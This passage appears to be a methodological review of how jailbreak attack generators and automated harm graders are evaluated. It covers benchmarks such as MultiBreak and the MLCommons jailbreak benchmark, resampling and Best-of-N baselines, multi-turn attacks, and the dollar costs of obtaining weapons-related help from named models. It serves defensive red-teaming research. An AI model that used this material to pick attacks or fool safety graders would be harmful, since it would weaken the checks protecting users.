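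Chouldechova and colleagues then asked whether sophisticated attacks do better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attack methods on eight models, counting the best of about 50 tries for each method but giving their baseline, the undisguised prompts, only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain prompts 50 tries as well, on Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the 160 prompts. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on this model, with a margin of 4 percentage points, and most of the others had stayed below 60%.

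The two teams used different graders, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 is only approximate. The 0.83 probably also overestimates real harm, because a grader's false alarms accumulate over 50 tries. But any method that counts the best of 50 replies has the same problem, so treating the methods equally is still the right way to compare them.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures are very weak evidence about the safety of current systems. But the argument applies to any system that sometimes gives different replies to the same request, because each extra try is another chance to succeed.

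A resampling baseline can change the interpretation of a result in either direction. Suppose that, with five tries per figure, the disguised requests in the folding test succeed for 24 of 100 figures and the plain requests succeed for 20. The disguises have added only four percentage points. If the plain requests instead succeed for 40, the generator is worse than no generator, and the 24% seriously understates what an attacker could get. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend a stronger baseline, Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the prompt on each try.

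### Reviewing the base prompts

The goals given to a generator limit how relevant its attacks can be. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 prompts to violate the usage policies of five large AI providers, ten for each of 16 categories. The models complied with many of these prompts at the first attempt, without any disguise. Overall compliance rates ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, another open model, and rates in some categories reached 0.8 to 0.94.

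Rates this high suggest either that the models are very unsafe or that the prompts ask for nothing harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found many that were harmless. The "adult content" category, for example, included questions about how to use dating apps successfully and how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these questions would not clearly violate any policy.

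They compared each of the ten prompts in the "political activities" category with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would clearly not violate it for two.

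Many of these prompts asked whether the model could do something, without giving the details it would need. One requested help producing a large number of social media posts for "my political campaign" but did not name the candidate or any issue. In the example replies that Chu and colleagues supplied, Llama 3 responded to this prompt by requesting more information. Another prompt, about campaign materials for different demographic groups, never mentioned politics, and the model replied as if it were about marketing. Only one prompt clearly tested the policy. It asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused to answer.

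Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce an explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. A model could refuse the one clear violation and answer the other nine prompts in general terms, and the attack success rate would be 90% even though the model had arguably broken no rule.

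This review covers only one category in depth, and the paper's own team made the judgements, not people who enforce OpenAI's policy. Even so, careful readers could not decide whether seven of the ten prompts violated the policy, which is a good reason for testers to have policy experts judge every base prompt before any attack. Testers could then rewrite the borderline prompts, or report the success rate with and without them.

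Some teams try to automate this review. Song and colleagues used a language model to check single-message goals, and kept existing multi-turn conversations only if they had a high attack success rate against commercial models. A high success rate is a doubtful test of whether a prompt is harmful, because models also comply readily with harmless requests. This filter works only if the grader reliably recognises harmless replies.

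### Coverage and diversity

Even a set of clearly harmful prompts may cover too narrow a range of goals. The most thorough recent attempt to measure this is *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of scripted conversations with two to six user messages. Song and colleagues compared it with four older collections of multi-turn attacks, using software to detect goals with nearly the same meaning. A higher diversity score means the goals differ more from each other.

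| Collection | Conversations | Distinct goals | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBreak | 10,389 | 2,665 | 0.942 |
| CoSafe | 1,400 | 961 | 0.843 |
| MHJ | 537 | 406 | 0.810 |
| SafeDialBench | 2,037 | 1,078 | 0.762 |
| RedQueen | 56,000 | 656 | 0.680 |

RedQueen has by far the most conversations and the lowest diversity, because its designers combined 1,400 goals with 40 templates, and fewer than half of the goals were distinct. A dataset's size alone is therefore a poor guide to its coverage. MultiBreak has about four conversations per distinct goal, so anyone who wants to generalise to new goals should treat it as a sample of 2,665 goals rather than 10,389 conversations.

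A diversity score also cannot show whether a test covers the right subjects. The folding testers could write 100 very different requests for birds and still miss every box and flower. To check coverage, they need a coverage map, a table with goals down the side, types of attack across the top and a count in every cell. An empty cell marks a combination of goal and attack type that was not tested, so the success rate is not evidence about that combination.

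The way MultiBreak was built also affects what it covers. Song and colleagues trained a generator on attacks that had worked, used it to write new ones and tried these on several models. They kept an attack if it succeeded often enough and still matched its goal, and asked another model to rewrite it if it worked on some models but not others. They then trained the generator again on the larger collection. They started with a pool of 3,010 goals and removed each goal once it had a successful attack, so the generator had to work on the remaining ones. This is a sensible way to avoid many variations on one success, but the benchmark omits goals for which no attack succeeded, and some of these are presumably the ones that are hardest to attack successfully.

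MultiBreak keeps only successful attacks, so its higher success rates than other collections are unsurprising. The largest reported lead was 54 percentage points, for a small DeepSeek model with LLaMA Guard as the grader. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the lead over the next collection on the same model was only about three points. Because both graders had also helped select the attacks, Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with two newer graders. MultiBreak still led on most models, but on Llama 3.1 it scored slightly below an older collection with both graders (58.6% against 60.4% with one of them).

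These results support using MultiBreak to test for weaknesses across many subjects. They are much weaker evidence that attackers would succeed at its highest single-try rate of 83%, because failed attacks were removed from the sample.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

The draft benchmark by Goel and colleagues comes closest to a complete coverage map. It applies every attack tactic to each of 1,200 plain prompts in twelve hazard categories, and weights all prompts equally and all tactics equally. The draft, version 0.5, came before the 2026 edition by Maple and colleagues, and both subtract the result under attack from the result without one.

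Goel and colleagues tested 39 text-only systems, all with published weights, and withheld their names. The share of safe replies fell from 79.89% without an attack to 60.07% with one. All 39 systems did worse, and 35 dropped by at least one grade on the benchmark's five-grade scale. In eleven of the twelve categories, the fall in safe replies was within six points of the average. In the sexual content category it was only 6.41 points, but the systems already gave unsafe replies to about 41% of the plain prompts there.

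The tactics varied far more in their effect than the categories did. Two tactics had a large effect on the overall result and the weakest had almost none, but every tactic except the weakest reduced the share of safe replies by more than 30 points on at least one system. In a smaller trial with five systems that accept images, one tactic succeeded every time against one system and never against another. Goel and colleagues conclude that the results "will depend critically on the choice of tactics". They want future versions to represent the attacks people use in practice.

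Averaging over tactics can make an assistant look safer than it is. In the folding test, five templates produced 60 successes in 500 attempts, an average of 12%, and at least one template worked for 24 of the 100 figures. If the testers add a sixth template that never works, the average falls to 10%, but the assistant is no safer because an attacker can still obtain all 24 guides. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that weak tactics lower their scores, and they do not present the benchmark as a risk assessment, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

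The choice of grader also makes the 20-point fall difficult to interpret. On 921 labelled items that Goel and colleagues had adapted with the attack techniques, the grader marked 29.7% of safe replies as unsafe and missed 17.1% of unsafe ones. With those error rates, it would on average flag 29.7% of replies from a perfectly safe system, and more from any other system. But it flagged only 20.1% of the replies to plain prompts. Unless the labelled items were unusually hard, the grader must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe replies to plain prompts than to disguised ones, which would account for part of the fall.

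The average gap was 7.57 points in the 2026 edition, compared with 19.81 in the earlier edition. The editions used different systems, prompts, attacks and graders, so the smaller gap does not show that AI systems became more resistant. The draft took its plain prompts from a public practice set, which developers could have used in training. Each attack was a single message built from a template or an encoding, with no optimisation and no attacker that learns from refusals.

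### Adaptive and fixed attacks

Adaptive testing has repeatedly shown that systems that resist a fixed set of attacks can fail against new ones tailored to their defences. A low success rate with fixed attacks is therefore mainly evidence about those attacks. That evidence weakens further once the attacks are public, because they can contaminate training data.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison of methods, testing 19 attack methods against 49 language models with PandaGuard, a framework they built. Random search, which tries changes to a prompt and keeps those that help, had the highest average success rate, at 24%. The best fixed template reached 15%. The gap is consistent with an advantage for searching, although the template did better than most of the more elaborate methods.

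Shen and colleagues used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write the attacks for every method that needed an attacker model. This removes one unfair advantage, but they overstate their case when they claim that the remaining differences come only from the design of the methods. A search normally sends many more queries than a template does. A weak attacker model also handicaps methods that rely on clever rewording, but not ready-made templates, which don't use one, so a stronger attacker model could change the ranking.

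The averages also hide large differences between systems. Without added defences, overall attack success rates were below 3% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but above 20% for DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen model. Some methods worked unexpectedly well on particular models. A developer therefore learns little about a new system from a method's average and has to try several methods on the system itself.

Multi-turn attacks provide more evidence that one type of test cannot replace another. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with both single messages and longer conversations. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% in conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models, so a single-message test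 could greatly underestimate or overestimate the success rate in longer conversations.

Song and colleagues also found that conversations succeeded more often than single messages with the same goals, and that the advantage grew with the number of messages. In one of the categories where single messages worked least well, six-message conversations raised the success rate by 44.8 percentage points. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the benchmark included only conversations that had already succeeded, whereas a separate generator wrote new single messages. The conversations were also scripted, so the experiment cannot show how much more an attacker would gain by responding to each reply.

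### Matching the budget

The rankings that Feng and colleagues saw change with the number of attempts have a parallel in *MultiBreak*. These are the results of Song and colleagues for two collections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader:

| Tries per conversation | MultiBreak | RedQueen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 38.3% |
| 5 | 84.9% | 78.1% |
| 10 | 88.5% | 89.0% |

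MultiBreak looks almost twice as effective as RedQueen when each gets one try, but there is practically no difference when each gets ten. A comparison that gave RedQueen five tries and MultiBreak one would put RedQueen ahead, at 78.1% to 69.6%. Testers should therefore give each generator the same number of tries, and preferably report results for several such numbers.

The same number of tries can take different amounts of effort, since one try may be a copied template and another a long conversation with an expensive attacker model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a 2026 post from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead reports the estimated cost in dollars of reliably getting each of four leading models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $24 for Grok in its weakest subject. For Claude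 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal attack (one that works across many requests) below an estimated $14,000.

Cost is easier to interpret than a success rate for someone deciding which attackers a system can deter, but the low figures are more reliable than the high ones. If an attack worked for $24, an attacker needs no more than $24. The $14,000 figure depends on the testers' skill, and someone with a better idea might spend far less.

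### Variation between runs

The same generator may have a lower success rate when an experiment is repeated, partly because the target system's replies vary. Chouldechova and colleagues set the model to always choose the most likely next word, which should produce the same reply to the same prompt every time. They still occasionally got different replies, which they attribute to rounding in the calculations and the way the software divided the model among several processors. The differences could be enough to change the grader's mark, so some prompts succeeded only some of the time when they should have succeeded either every time or not at all.

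The generator also adds variation, because most generators make random choices that depend on a starting number called a seed. A different seed can lead the search to different attacks. Resampling the target's replies does not measure this variation because the attacks stay the same, so testers have to rerun the whole generator with different seeds.

Suppose the folding testers do this five times on the same 100 figures and get success rates of 12%, 20%, 24%, 30% and 39%. The average is 25%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Random variation in the assistant's replies could explain a standard deviation of about 4 points at most, so much of the rest must come from the generator. A developer who ran the generator once before changing a filter and once afterwards could see the rate fall from 39% to 12% even if the change had no effect.

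Published comparisons seldom report this spread. Chouldechova and colleagues provide good data on repeated replies, and Song and colleagues on repeated tries at the same conversations, but neither experiment measures how much rebuilding the attacks from a new seed would change the results.

### Comparison with human testers

There is little direct evidence that automated attackers find what skilled people would find. *MultiBreak* offers an indirect comparison through MHJ, an older collection of 537 conversations by human red-teamers. With LLaMA Guard as the judge, the human conversations succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini on the first try 40.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for MultiBreak. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the figures were 70.1% and 80.4%.

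This does not show that the generator is better than people. The red-teamers wrote their messages for an earlier study, and Song and colleagues replayed them to models the red-teamers had never seen. A person talking to GPT-4.1-mini would have read its replies and changed their approach. MultiBreak's conversations, by contrast, had been selected using the same two graders. People who checked a sample of the results also often disagreed with those graders.

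A comparison on equal terms should also record which goals the people and the generator each achieve, because equal success rates can hide different weaknesses. Suppose each obtains guides for 24 of the 100 figures. If 22 of those figures are the same, the generator is a reasonable substitute for the people, at least for these figures. If only six are the same, the generator has missed 18 figures for which people obtained guides, and the combined results show that guides can be obtained for at least 42.

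### Evidence for a generator

Testers who want others to trust their generator need six kinds of evidence, and no single study here provides them all.

| Evidence | Mistake it helps to prevent | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy experts review each base prompt | Counting answers to harmless requests as successes | Chouldechova and colleagues, for one category |
| A coverage map | Missing subjects, or many copies of one attack | Goel and colleagues for the full grid; Song and colleagues for duplicate goals |
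| A resampling baseline | Crediting the generator with the effect of repetition | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Matched budgets | Rewarding a generator for extra tries or a better attacker model | Song and colleagues for tries; Shen and colleagues for the attacker model |
| Repeated runs with new seeds | Mistaking a lucky run for a real difference | Chouldechova and colleagues, for replies only |
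| Skilled people with the same goals and limits | Mistaking a weak generator for a safe system | Song and colleagues, indirectly |

An expert could read the 100 folding prompts in a day, and a resampling baseline needs only 500 more queries. Human testers are much more expensive, but they matter most when the reported success rate is low. If the generator obtains guides for only 2% of the figures, a developer will want to announce that the assistant is safe, but a few skilled people with five attempts per figure could quickly show that it is not.

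## Audits of automated graders against human labels

Even a strong attack generator is of little use if the grader miscounts its results. Testers use software to grade replies because there are often thousands, too many to read by hand. Several teams have checked these graders by having people label some of the same replies. Some graders match the human labels more than 90% of the time, others do no better than chance, and one widely used classifier has done both. Much of this variation comes from differences in which replies people labelled.

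### How graders decide

The simplest grader is a keyword rule, which looks for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts a reply as a success if it finds none. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 papers on jailbreaking and found that most relied on such rules. Keyword rules fail in both directions. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents about the danger, but it didn't use a stock phrase, so the rule counted the warning as a successful attack. Conversely, a reply that begins "I cannot recommend this, but" and then explains how to fold a paper crane would count as a refusal.

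A trained classifier learns from replies that people have labelled. The one that appears most often in these audits is the HarmBench classifier, a version of Llama 2 that reads the request and the reply and answers yes or no. It is fast and its results are repeatable, but they may be inaccurate for replies unlike those in its training data.

A general language model can grade without special training. Testers give it the request, the reply and some instructions, which may be a single question ("does the reply comply?") or a longer rubric. The rubric from StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark, covers whether the tested model refused and how specific and convincing its answer is. Instructions are easy to change, but the grader may still apply the idea of harm it learned in its own safety training. Huang and colleagues chose graders with looser safety filters because stricter models often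 refused to process harmful text, which left gaps in the data.

Checklists replace the general question with several narrow ones. For each of their 200 harmful requests, Huang and colleagues listed up to three "entities" and up to three "actions" that an attacker would need from the reply, 4.3 points on average, and had six safety experts review the lists. For a paper crane, the list might include a square sheet, the first base fold and the fold that forms the head. The grader only has to say whether each point appears, and the score of a reply is

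S = points present / points on the list

The attack success rate in *GuidedBench* is the average of S over all requests, so it measures something different from the usual rate. A result of 30% could mean complete guides for 30% of the requests, or 30% of the steps for every request. The best attack in the benchmark averaged about 30%, although rates above 90% had been reported elsewhere for some of the same methods. Huang and colleagues conclude that earlier tests exaggerated the danger. That is probably right in part, but they also changed the requests and gave partial credit for partial answers, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

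Testers can also combine several graders in a panel, usually by majority vote. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

### Reconstructing the request

Davis and colleagues propose grading a reply by identifying which request it would answer, rather than by judging whether it answers the original request.

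A language model first reads only the reply and writes the request that its content would satisfy, leaving out anything the reply only repeats or refuses. If nothing is left, the reply counts as a failure. Otherwise a second query generates five decoys, which are similar to the original request but ask for something slightly different. If the original request was for a paper crane, a decoy might ask for a paper swan. Each of five further queries compares the reconstructed request with one decoy and selects whichever asks for the same thing as the original, or neither. The reply counts as a success if the reconstructed request wins at least three of the five comparisons.

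This measures whether the request is recoverable from the reply, which is not quite the same as whether the reply is harmful. Davis and colleagues describe the gap with two numbers. Let α be the largest share of harmful replies from which the request cannot be recovered, and β the largest share of harmless replies from which it can. If r is the share of all replies with a correct reconstruction, the true attack success rate φ lies in this range:

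(r − β) / (1 − β) ≤ φ ≤ r / (1 − α)

Testers cannot observe r directly, but they can estimate it from q, the average share of comparisons that the reconstruction wins. If a correct reconstruction wins a comparison with probability p₁ and an incorrect one with probability p₀, then

r = (q − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

For example, if q is 0.30, p₁ is 0.80 and p₀ is 0.05, then r is 0.25/0.75, or one third. With β at 0.02 and α at 0.40, the true rate is between 32% and 56%. These values of β and α are realistic. On human-labelled replies from the Sorry-Bench benchmark, Davis and colleagues found that β was close to zero for refusals and about 0.06 for incoherent text. They found that α was about 0.4 for replies that did fulfil the request, so the method handles refusals very well but misses many genuine successes.

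### One set of replies, many success rates

Two of the audits use the same 596 replies from the validation set of the HarmBench classifier. Three people labelled each reply, and a majority judged 270 (45%) harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the classifier and three language models with these labels. Davis and colleagues tested a keyword rule, and used three newer language models to test a plain yes-or-no question, the StrongREJECT rubric and their own method. The second column below gives the success rate each grader would have produced, calculated from the counts and error rates in the two papers. The true-positive rate, which both papers call recall, is the share of harmful replies the grader labelled harmful.

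| Grader | Marked as successes | Precision | True-positive rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 45% | – | – | – |
| Refusal-phrase rule | 65% | 63% | 90% | Davis and colleagues |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 84% | 97% | Gao |
| Yes-or-no question, Gemma 4 12B | 36% | 73% | 59% | Davis and colleagues |
| Yes-or-no question, Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 81% | 65% | Gao |
| Yes-or-no question, Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 94% | 17% | Gao |
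| Yes-or-no question, Qwen 3.5 9B | 1% | 50% | 1% | Davis and colleagues |
| StrongREJECT rubric, three models | 9–14% | 65–77% | 13–23% | Davis and colleagues |
| Reconstruction, three models | 20–36% | 85–89% | 39–71% | Davis and colleagues |

The success rate for the same replies ranges from 1% to 65%, depending on the grader. The classifier comes closest to the human labels, with an accuracy of 90%, but it has an advantage because HarmBench's designers built this dataset to validate it. Davis and colleagues left trained classifiers out of their comparison for a similar reason.

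The language models' low true-positive rates may be partly due to their size, since all of them were small by current standards, and to Gao not adjusting the wording of the question. Davis and colleagues had to choose their own cut-off for the StrongREJECT rubric, and a lower one would have caught more harmful replies. A leading model with a carefully written rubric would probably do much better. But many testers use a cheap model and a one-line question, and they have no reason to expect that improvement.

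The reconstruction method performs less well here than its paper suggests. Davis and colleagues mainly compare graders by the average gap between their scores and the human ones, and the method had the smallest gap. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the true-positive rate, ranged from 0.54 to 0.79 depending on the language model. The crude keyword rule scored 0.74, higher than the method did with two of the three models.

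Its results also show how much precision depends on the base rate, the share of replies that are actually harmful. On a second dataset, from StrongREJECT, people had labelled only 21% of 1,361 replies harmful. The method's false-positive rate was 9–11%, only slightly higher than the 5–9% on the HarmBench replies, but precision fell to 63–68% because there were many more harmless replies and fewer harmful ones. The method marked 19–22% of the StrongREJECT replies as successes, almost exactly the right share, but about a third of those it marked were harmless. The share was nearly right because the false positives happened to cancel out the missed successes, which would not happen with a different mixture of replies.

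Davis and colleagues also warn that changing only the language model used for grading can shift a success rate by up to 82 percentage points. For an optimisation attack called I-GCG, the yes-or-no question gave a success rate of 6% with one model and 88% with another, while reconstruction gave between 36% and 48%. The claim is somewhat overstated because each language model also guided the attack while it was running. The team was therefore comparing separate runs of 50 attempts each, and the gap mixes differences in grading with differences in the attacks. Separating the two would require regrading the same replies with each model.

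### Accuracy near chance

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) present the most pessimistic audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They argue that testers usually validate graders on the wrong material. Attacks can produce distorted text, each target model has its own style, and some subjects are harder to judge than others, so a grader that does well on ordinary replies may fail on red-team replies.

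The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and ran five common attacks on four target models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and one each from the Llama and Qwen families. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies on a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance without reservations). Replies rated 3 or higher, including partial answers with heavy caveats, counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired workers through the labelling company Labelbox for the other 4,272. The workers had to pass a ten-example quiz. The researchers also checked 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

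To compare four automated graders, Schwinn and colleagues selected 2,746 of the labelled replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of attack and target model. Random guessing would be 50% accurate on this set, and many of the graders' results were close to that. The HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on replies from Llama 3.1 8B to the plain requests and 58% accurate on replies from the larger Gemma model to the same kind of request.

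Moving the cut-off between harmless and harmful can sometimes make a grader that gives scores more accurate. Schwinn and colleagues tested whether this would help by measuring AUROC, the probability that the grader scores a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. On the Llama replies, the AUROC of a grader called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no cut-off would have worked well.

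They also followed several attacks through optimisation. People did not rate the later replies as clearly more harmful than the earlier ones, and the later replies were no easier for the graders to judge. The generator may have been improving at getting past refusals, or at triggering the grader, without obtaining more dangerous content.

Correcting for the grader's false alarms changed success rates most for Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a request, here up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it. False alarms accumulate over so many attempts, so Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply had a 22% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, ten flagged replies would include at least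 one harmful one about 92% of the time (1 − 0.78¹⁰). Collecting more replies helps less when the grader misjudges a request every time, because all ten flags may be wrong for the same reason.

### How the choice of replies affects the result

Schwinn and colleagues first ran every reply through a trained version of the StrongREJECT grader, then had people label only the replies it flagged as harmful, rather than a random sample. The great majority of replies were refusals or irrelevant, and paying people to confirm this would have used up the budget. The "near chance" result therefore describes performance only on replies that this grader had already flagged.

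The effect can be large. In the HarmBench data, the classifier flagged 315 of 596 replies, of which 263 were harmful and 52 harmless. If an auditor had labelled only those 315 and then drawn a balanced sample of 52 harmful and 52 harmless replies, the classifier's accuracy on the sample would have been exactly 50%, because it had flagged all 104. Yet it classified about 90% of the full set correctly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a different grader, StrongREJECT, as its filter, so the effect was presumably weaker, but any grader that tends to flag the same replies as StrongREJECT will lose accuracy in the same way. An accuracy of 50% may therefore mean that a grader shares the filter's mistakes, not that its answers are random.

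The result still matters because these hard cases determine the success rate. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 replies. A filter flags 200 of them, of which 44 are harmful, and the other 9,800 are all plain refusals. A second grader recognises every refusal but labels the 200 flagged replies at random, with even odds. It grades about 9,900 of the 10,000 replies correctly, an accuracy of 99%. But it reports about 100 successes when there were 44, and only about 22 of those it reports are harmful. Someone who audited a random sample would approve this grader, but it should be rejected for measuring attacks, as an audit of the flagged replies would show.

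Because the audit labelled only flagged replies, it also cannot show how many harmful replies the filter missed. The 6,642 labels would not reveal whether a grader was far too strict or far too lenient on unflagged replies.

The paper also contains a misprint. It says that people rated 1,437 replies harmful (78%) and 5,205 harmless (22%), but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. The counts appear to be right and the percentages swapped, because the paper also reports that replies became rarer at each step from level 1 to level 5. The abstract for the ICML 2026 conference gives neither percentage. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the replies that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless. This share depends on the attacks in the study and how many replies people labelled from each, so it isn't a general error rate for StrongREJECT. Davis and colleagues tested a different version of StrongREJECT,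 a rubric applied by small language models, and found that it missed most harmful replies. A report that says only "graded with StrongREJECT" therefore doesn't identify which grader the testers used.

Label errors are unlikely to explain the low accuracy. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a perfect grader would still match about 95% of them. But the 90 checked assignments are only about 2% of the workers' total, and the true error rate on borderline replies could be higher.

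### Audits that find high agreement

Huang and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They drew 700 cases at random from 32,491, had two experts label them independently, and compared the experts' labels with those of three language models. The experts agreed with each other on 93.43% of the cases. The models' agreement ranged from 92.49% to 97.14% with one expert and from 88.54% to 94.86% with the other.

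These are raw percentages, which look better when successes are rare. The average score for the main set of requests was about 13% across the benchmark's ten attacks. If each expert had marked 13% of the cases as successes, the agreement between experts would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71, and the worst agreement between an expert and a model to about 0.49. Both are respectable for this kind of task, but much less impressive than "93%" and "89%" suggest. The actual kappas depend on how many successes the experts marked.

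The random sample helps to explain why this audit found much higher agreement than *A Coin Flip for Safety*, since such a sample would have contained many easy refusals. The graders, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were also stronger, and the checklists left less room for interpretation. It is easier to agree on whether a reply mentions a square sheet of paper than on whether it is harmful. High agreement shows that people and models can apply the checklist consistently, but not that it lists the right things, which depends on the experts who reviewed it.

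Huang and colleagues separately collected replies that had failed in misleading ways and counted how often each grader marked them as successes. A refusal-phrase rule did so for 88% of replies that merely rephrased the request, HarmBench's method for 64% and the checklist for 5%. For garbled text, the rates were 74%, 36% and 4%. The ranking is believable, but the exact rates are less certain because another language model picked out the failed replies, and a few of them contained some harmful information.

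They also report that scores varied much less between language models with the checklist, with an average variance of about 0.008, compared with 0.043 to 0.045 for three other grading methods. Part of this improvement comes from how the scores are calculated. Graders that can only answer 0 or 1 differ by a full point whenever they disagree, while two checklist graders that disagree about one item in four differ by only 0.25. The checklist scores were also low, which left less room for variation. The improvement is probably real, but smaller than it appears from these variances.

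At the other extreme, people often disagreed with the graders about MultiBreak's results. Its conversations had all passed those same graders, so the graders' false alarms were concentrated in the material that people checked.

| Reason for different results | Audits with higher agreement | Audits with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Huang and colleagues drew cases at random | Schwinn and colleagues used only flagged replies |
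| Base rate | Obvious refusals raise raw agreement | A balanced set makes guessing worth only 50% |
| Rubric | A checklist for each request | One general question or definition of harm |
| Target model and attack | Gao used the replies that HarmBench collected to validate its classifier | Schwinn and colleagues used newer models and found that accuracy varied with each combination |

Developers should be cautious about relying on an agreement figure from another paper, even for the same grader, because the HarmBench classifier's agreement with human labels was 90% on one set of replies and 45% on another. A developer of the paper-folding assistant needs human labels for that assistant's replies to the attacks in the test, including some replies that the grader flagged and some that it did not.

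### Agreement between graders

Comparing graders with each other is much cheaper than comparing them with people. In their large comparison of attacks, Shen and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.071 to 0.126 between a refusal-phrase rule and three language models. The rule gave much higher success rates than the models for every type of attack and harm. Nobody labelled replies by hand for this comparison, so it cannot show which grader was right.

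Two graders can largely agree on which replies are worse and still have a kappa this low if they differ on how harmful a reply must be to count as a success. Shen and colleagues count a reply as a success only if the language model gives it the maximum score of 10, whereas the rule accepts any reply without a refusal phrase. Suppose the rule marks 60% of replies as successes, and the language model marks 5%, all of which the rule also marks. The two would agree on 45% of replies, compared with 41% expected by chance, and kappa would be about 0.07.

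The three language models agreed moderately well. They agreed most on sexual content and harassment, and least on malware and economic harm, where it is harder to tell dangerous instructions from ordinary educational material. GPT-4o was stricter than the other two, even though all three had the same instructions.

It is tempting to treat agreement as a sign that the graders are right, and Schwinn and colleagues tested this directly. For each reply, let p be the share of graders that call it harmful. Their "concordance score" is

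S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the votes are split. With four graders, a unanimous vote scores 1, a three-to-one vote scores about 0.19 and a tie scores 0. The team averaged these scores for each of the 100 requests, compared them with the graders' accuracy and found no dependable relationship. For several requests, the graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

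The researchers confirmed that graders share their mistakes by examining replies that three of the four graders got wrong. The remaining grader's accuracy fell from slightly above 50% to as low as 17% on these replies, whereas it would have stayed about the same if mistakes were independent. A panel of these graders would therefore repeat the shared mistakes with more apparent confidence. Averaging their scores did not produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either. The researchers turned 971 replies that three of the four graders got wrong into a dataset for testing future graders.

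Schwinn and colleagues also propose keeping only requests that graders can judge. Using the 41 most reliable of the 100 requests raised average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline that the paper reports as 57% in one place and 53% in another. This gain is likely to shrink on new data, because they selected requests by the graders' accuracy and then reported accuracy on those same requests, some of which probably scored well by chance. Even 70% accuracy on a balanced set means that three in ten grades are wrong. Dropping 59 requests also narrows the test, which is a serious problem if the subjects that are hard to grade, such as subtle propaganda, are also the ones that a developer most needs to test.

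### Limits of human labels

All of these audits treat human labels as correct, although Ganguli and colleagues found that people also disagree about which replies are harmful. Huang and colleagues say that human labels are not an absolute gold standard, and one of their experts agreed with DeepSeek-V3 more often (97%) than with the other expert (93%). When the two experts disagree, at least one has made a mistake or understood the task differently, and a model whose label matches one expert's will look partly wrong because it differs from the other's.

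Small errors by human labelers matter most when a system is well protected. If 10 of 500 replies are harmful, and an expert finds all ten but also mislabels 2% of the harmless ones, the expert will count about 20 successes. The measured success rate is then about twice the true rate, even though the expert labeled 98% of the replies correctly. Taking the majority of three labels, as HarmBench does, removes many careless mistakes, but it also hides disagreement, because a reply that two of the three people labeled harmful counts the same as one that all three did.

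A grader and a person can disagree without either being wrong, because "harmful" has at least two meanings. Schwinn and colleagues told people to judge whether the model was willing to comply and to ignore whether its answer was correct, so malicious code that would never run could still count as fully harmful. The checklists of Huang and colleagues instead require specific content that an attacker could use. A confident guide to folding a paper crane that produces only a crumpled ball would get the top rating of 5 on the first scale, but would score close to zero on a good checklist. If a grader built for one definition is audited against labels based on the other, its accuracy will be low even when both the grader and the people have applied their own definitions correctly.

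Which definition is better depends on the purpose of the test. Refusal training is supposed to change willingness, so measuring willingness suits a developer checking whether that training worked. It also gives earlier warning, because a more capable successor that is equally willing might supply a guide that works. Usefulness matters more for estimating how much harm a system could do today, and a test based on willingness will overstate that harm for a model that often gets things wrong. Chemical and biological weapons are probably the clearest case for judging usefulness, since an answer can look thorough and still omit something essential.

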